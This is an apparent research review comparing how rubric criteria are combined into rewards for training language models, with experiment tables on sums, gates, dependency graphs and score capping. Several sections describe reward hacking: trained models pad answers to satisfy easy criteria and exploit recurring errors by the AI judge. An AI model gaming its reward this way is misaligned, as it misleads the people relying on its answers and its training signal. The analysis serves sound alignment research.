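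Suppose three criteria each have 10% of the total weight, and the model meets them independently 20%, 50% and 90% of the time. Under a sum, an extra percentage point on any of them adds 0.1 points to a reward out of 100. If they are grouped so that the model earns the combined 30% only by meeting all three, the extra percentage point adds 0.135, 0.054 and 0.03 points respectively. The criterion the model meets least often becomes the best one to improve, as it would be with a rater who judges a response by its worst flaw, unless it is too hard for the model to improve on.

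The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
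| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Regrouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Halving the response limit cut the average answer to 6,800 characters but recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Giving critical criteria extra weight didn't help either.

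These results are weaker evidence for strict, non-compensatory rules than they seem. Partial credit and a single overall score both did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. In all the better rewards, no criterion earns its own fixed amount. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the arithmetic, because nobody multiplied the original verdicts together. Instead, the judge gave one verdict for each group of criteria, and it may have assessed the answers differently when considering several criteria at once.

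Training with ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's score. The reward adds the group scores together, so extra material that completes another group raises it. The average answer was 9,800 characters long.

Penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior made a bigger difference. With a mild penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while training on the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A penalty four times as strong raised the sum's appropriateness score to 49.3, but its coverage score to only 28.4.

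### Is the sum to blame, or the checklist?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had found the same reversal a few months earlier but explained it differently. Judges with the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. They attributed the reversal to checklists that leave out important ways for an answer to fail. Changing the formula that combines the criteria can't reward a focused answer if none of the criteria measure focus.

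The ProRubric experiments offer some support for both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and gave it between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The appropriateness score of the model trained on the sum then rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as large a gain as regrouping had produced. ProRubric's score rose from 36.8 to 43.1. A large gain isn't surprising, because the new criterion covers nearly what the physicians' criteria measure, but it shows that a missing criterion can matter about as much as the combination rule.

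The effect of training on a sum also depends on the subject. On a set of general criteria for appropriateness, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. In science, regrouping the criteria with the same wording recovered only about 3 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The science criteria often required actual derivations, which the model couldn't satisfy by naming things.

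Judges also disagreed about whether training had made the science answers worse. Without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in nearly every decided pair, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90%. The trained model's answers covered more but also rambled more, so the choice depends on how much weight a judge gives to completeness.

### Gates on essential criteria

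A *gate* cancels the reward when an answer fails an essential criterion. Without one, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out, good work on minor criteria can offset a failure on a major one. Their reward for questions about images is

$$R = m \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, from 0 to 1. The gate $m$ is 0 if any essential score is below 0.5, or if the answer meets two or more essential criteria only partly. Otherwise it is 1. Essential scores of 1 and 0.5 keep the reward, while two scores of 0.5 lose all of it. A separate gate cancels the reward for faults such as endless repetition.

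Models trained this way averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models trained only on whether the final answer was right. The improvement can't be attributed to the gate alone, because Yu and colleagues also added the checklists and rescaled the scores within each group of answers.

### Criteria that depend on each other

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a softer version of the same idea. Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. For example, citing evidence deserves less credit if the facts are wrong. A language model draws a graph of these dependencies for each checklist, and the reward discounts a criterion when the ones it depends on look doubtful:

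$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit for criterion $i$ that remains if criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ doesn't apply without $j$. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

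Suppose the judge scores the use of evidence at 0.9 and factual accuracy at 0.2, and the credit for evidence depends strongly on accuracy. That credit falls to 0.32. If the accuracy score is 0.45 instead, the credit is 0.50, whereas a gate with an accuracy cutoff of 0.5 would give none.

Lv and colleagues trained two models under each rule and averaged their scores on three benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
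|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft graph | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates. Lv and colleagues think the gates threw away deserved credit whenever the judge was unsure or mistaken. When human annotators thought a dependent criterion deserved its credit, hard gates kept 23% of that credit and the soft graph kept 65%.

Rewriting the criteria to mention their dependencies, and then using a plain sum, raised Qwen2.5-7B to 69.9. That is more than half of the graph's gain, so wording matters here too. Because the benchmarks also use checklists, these scores measure something closer to coverage than to appropriateness. They don't show whether the graph would prevent the decline that appeared under the physicians' criteria.

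### When equal weights aren't equal

A sum can also go wrong because of how the judge expresses its scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges whose score $D_k$ is the log-probability of answering "yes" to criterion $k$ minus that of answering "no". The *reward gain* of a criterion is the difference between its average score when answers meet it and when they don't:

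$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{not met}]$$

With equal weights, meeting a criterion with a gain of 20 adds four times as much to the total as meeting one with a gain of 5. Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by using the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, but rankings got worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion.

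They cap extreme scores instead:

$$h_{ik} = \min\{c_+, \max\{c_-, D_{ik}\}\}$$

The limits $c_-$ and $c_+$ are the typical low and high scores among the current answers. Suppose answer A scores 4, 4 and −5 on three criteria and answer B scores −4, −4 and 20. B has the higher sum, 12 to 3, although A meets two criteria and B only one. Limiting each score to between −4 and 4 changes the sums to 4 for A and −4 for B.

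Capping raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. When Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks, its score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the raw sum and to 52.2 with capped scores.

A cap stops one criterion from deciding the result, whereas a gate allows it to. Capping makes sense when a score is extreme only because the judge is confident, but less sense when the criterion is whether the response says to call an ambulance. The capped scores still add up, so easily met criteria can make up for a missed essential one.

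*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also sums the criteria, but leaves out a random subset of them at each training step so that the model can't rely on a simple template. If the criteria have equal weights, each still adds the same amount to the reward on average, so the easiest ones to meet remain the best target.

### One judgment over the whole list

Developers can avoid choosing a formula by asking the judge for a single score. Gunjal and colleagues call this *implicit aggregation*. Their judge sees the whole checklist, with labels such as "essential", and rates the answer from 1 to 10. This method gave them their best results overall. They call the weighted sum *explicit aggregation*, and describe fixed sums as easier to control but potentially brittle.

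In the ProRubric experiments, a single overall score matched ProRubric on both measures without grouping the criteria. It also lowered the reward by 4.5 points when an answer recommended a needless test, even though no criterion mentioned such tests. Scoring the whole answer can evidently penalize faults the checklist leaves out.

The drawback is that the developer no longer knows how the judge combines the criteria. It may average them, put extra weight on the worst failure, or favor long answers. Developers could find out with the insertion test described earlier, which adds the same aside to strong and weak answers. The test would be much cheaper with an AI judge than with people.

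### The case against gates

Gates can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because every $A_i$ is zero when all eight answers to a question get the same reward. When ProRubric merged each checklist into one all-or-nothing group, about two-thirds of the sets of eight answers tied, and coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. We would expect about that many ties if each answer had a 5% chance of passing, since all eight would then fail 66% of the time.

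Long checklists make this worse. An answer that has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria has only an 11% chance of meeting them all. If only a perfect answer passes, one that meets nine criteria gets the same reward as one that meets two. For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) advises against reducing partial credit to pass or fail. A weighted sum of ten yes-or-no criteria can take 1,024 values if every combination of weights gives a different total.

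Gates also let one mistaken check remove the whole reward. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets. A perfect answer to a ten-item checklist loses 5% of its reward on average under a sum, but has a 40% chance of losing all of it under a gate. The standard deviation of its reward is about 0.07 under the sum and 0.49 under the gate. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues more generally that independent errors average out across the criteria in a sum.

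Real errors aren't all independent, however, and a model can learn to exploit the ones that recur. Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, the share of these that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Errors like these bias the reward in one direction, so adding more criteria won't cancel them.

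In about a third of the mistakes, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one of them. This should worry anyone who groups criteria. ProRubric turns a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into a few very demanding ones, so it depends on the judge to check that an answer meets every part of a criterion.

It therefore seems safer to reserve gates for a few serious failures that the judge can detect reliably, and to give partial credit for everything else. A missing emergency referral might qualify for a gate, but a poor explanation of the diagnosis probably wouldn't.

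### Why changing the formula can seem not to matter

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found no consistent benefit from changing how the criteria combine. They kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and measured how often each formula picked the better of two answers. With one judge, a flat weighted sum was right 73.2% of the time, and combining the criteria through a tree of categories was right 72.6% of the time. With another judge, the figures were 73.0% and 71.3%. An alternative weighting scheme made little difference.

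This result is compatible with the large effects in training, partly because Qian and colleagues compared formulas that weight the criteria differently but include no gate. Changing the weights also had no effect in the ProRubric experiments, and Dawes had already shown with equal-weight models that exact weights can matter little for prediction.

The other reason is that errors can be rare enough among existing answers for a reward model with the wrong rule to pass its tests, then become common once training favors high scores. Suppose 2% of a model's answers miss the key decision but get the highest scores because they meet many easy criteria. Only about 4% of random pairs contain such an answer, but if we generate 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score, we get a faulty answer 73% of the time. Training repeats this kind of selection over hundreds of steps.

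Fan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, capping extreme scores raised accuracy on pairs of answers from 93.4% to 94.0% on one of their datasets, and added 6.4 points to the writing score of the model they trained with the same judge. The two scales aren't comparable, but a change that makes little difference in evaluation can evidently matter in training.

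Researchers could test this directly by taking answers from the untrained model and from several points in training on the sum, then using both a sum and a grouped rule to pick the better answer in pairs from each stage. If training favors answers on which the rules differ, the rules should agree on most of the early pairs and on fewer and fewer of the later ones. Physicians could then judge the pairs on which the rules disagree, which would also show whether the AI judges were right about the decline.
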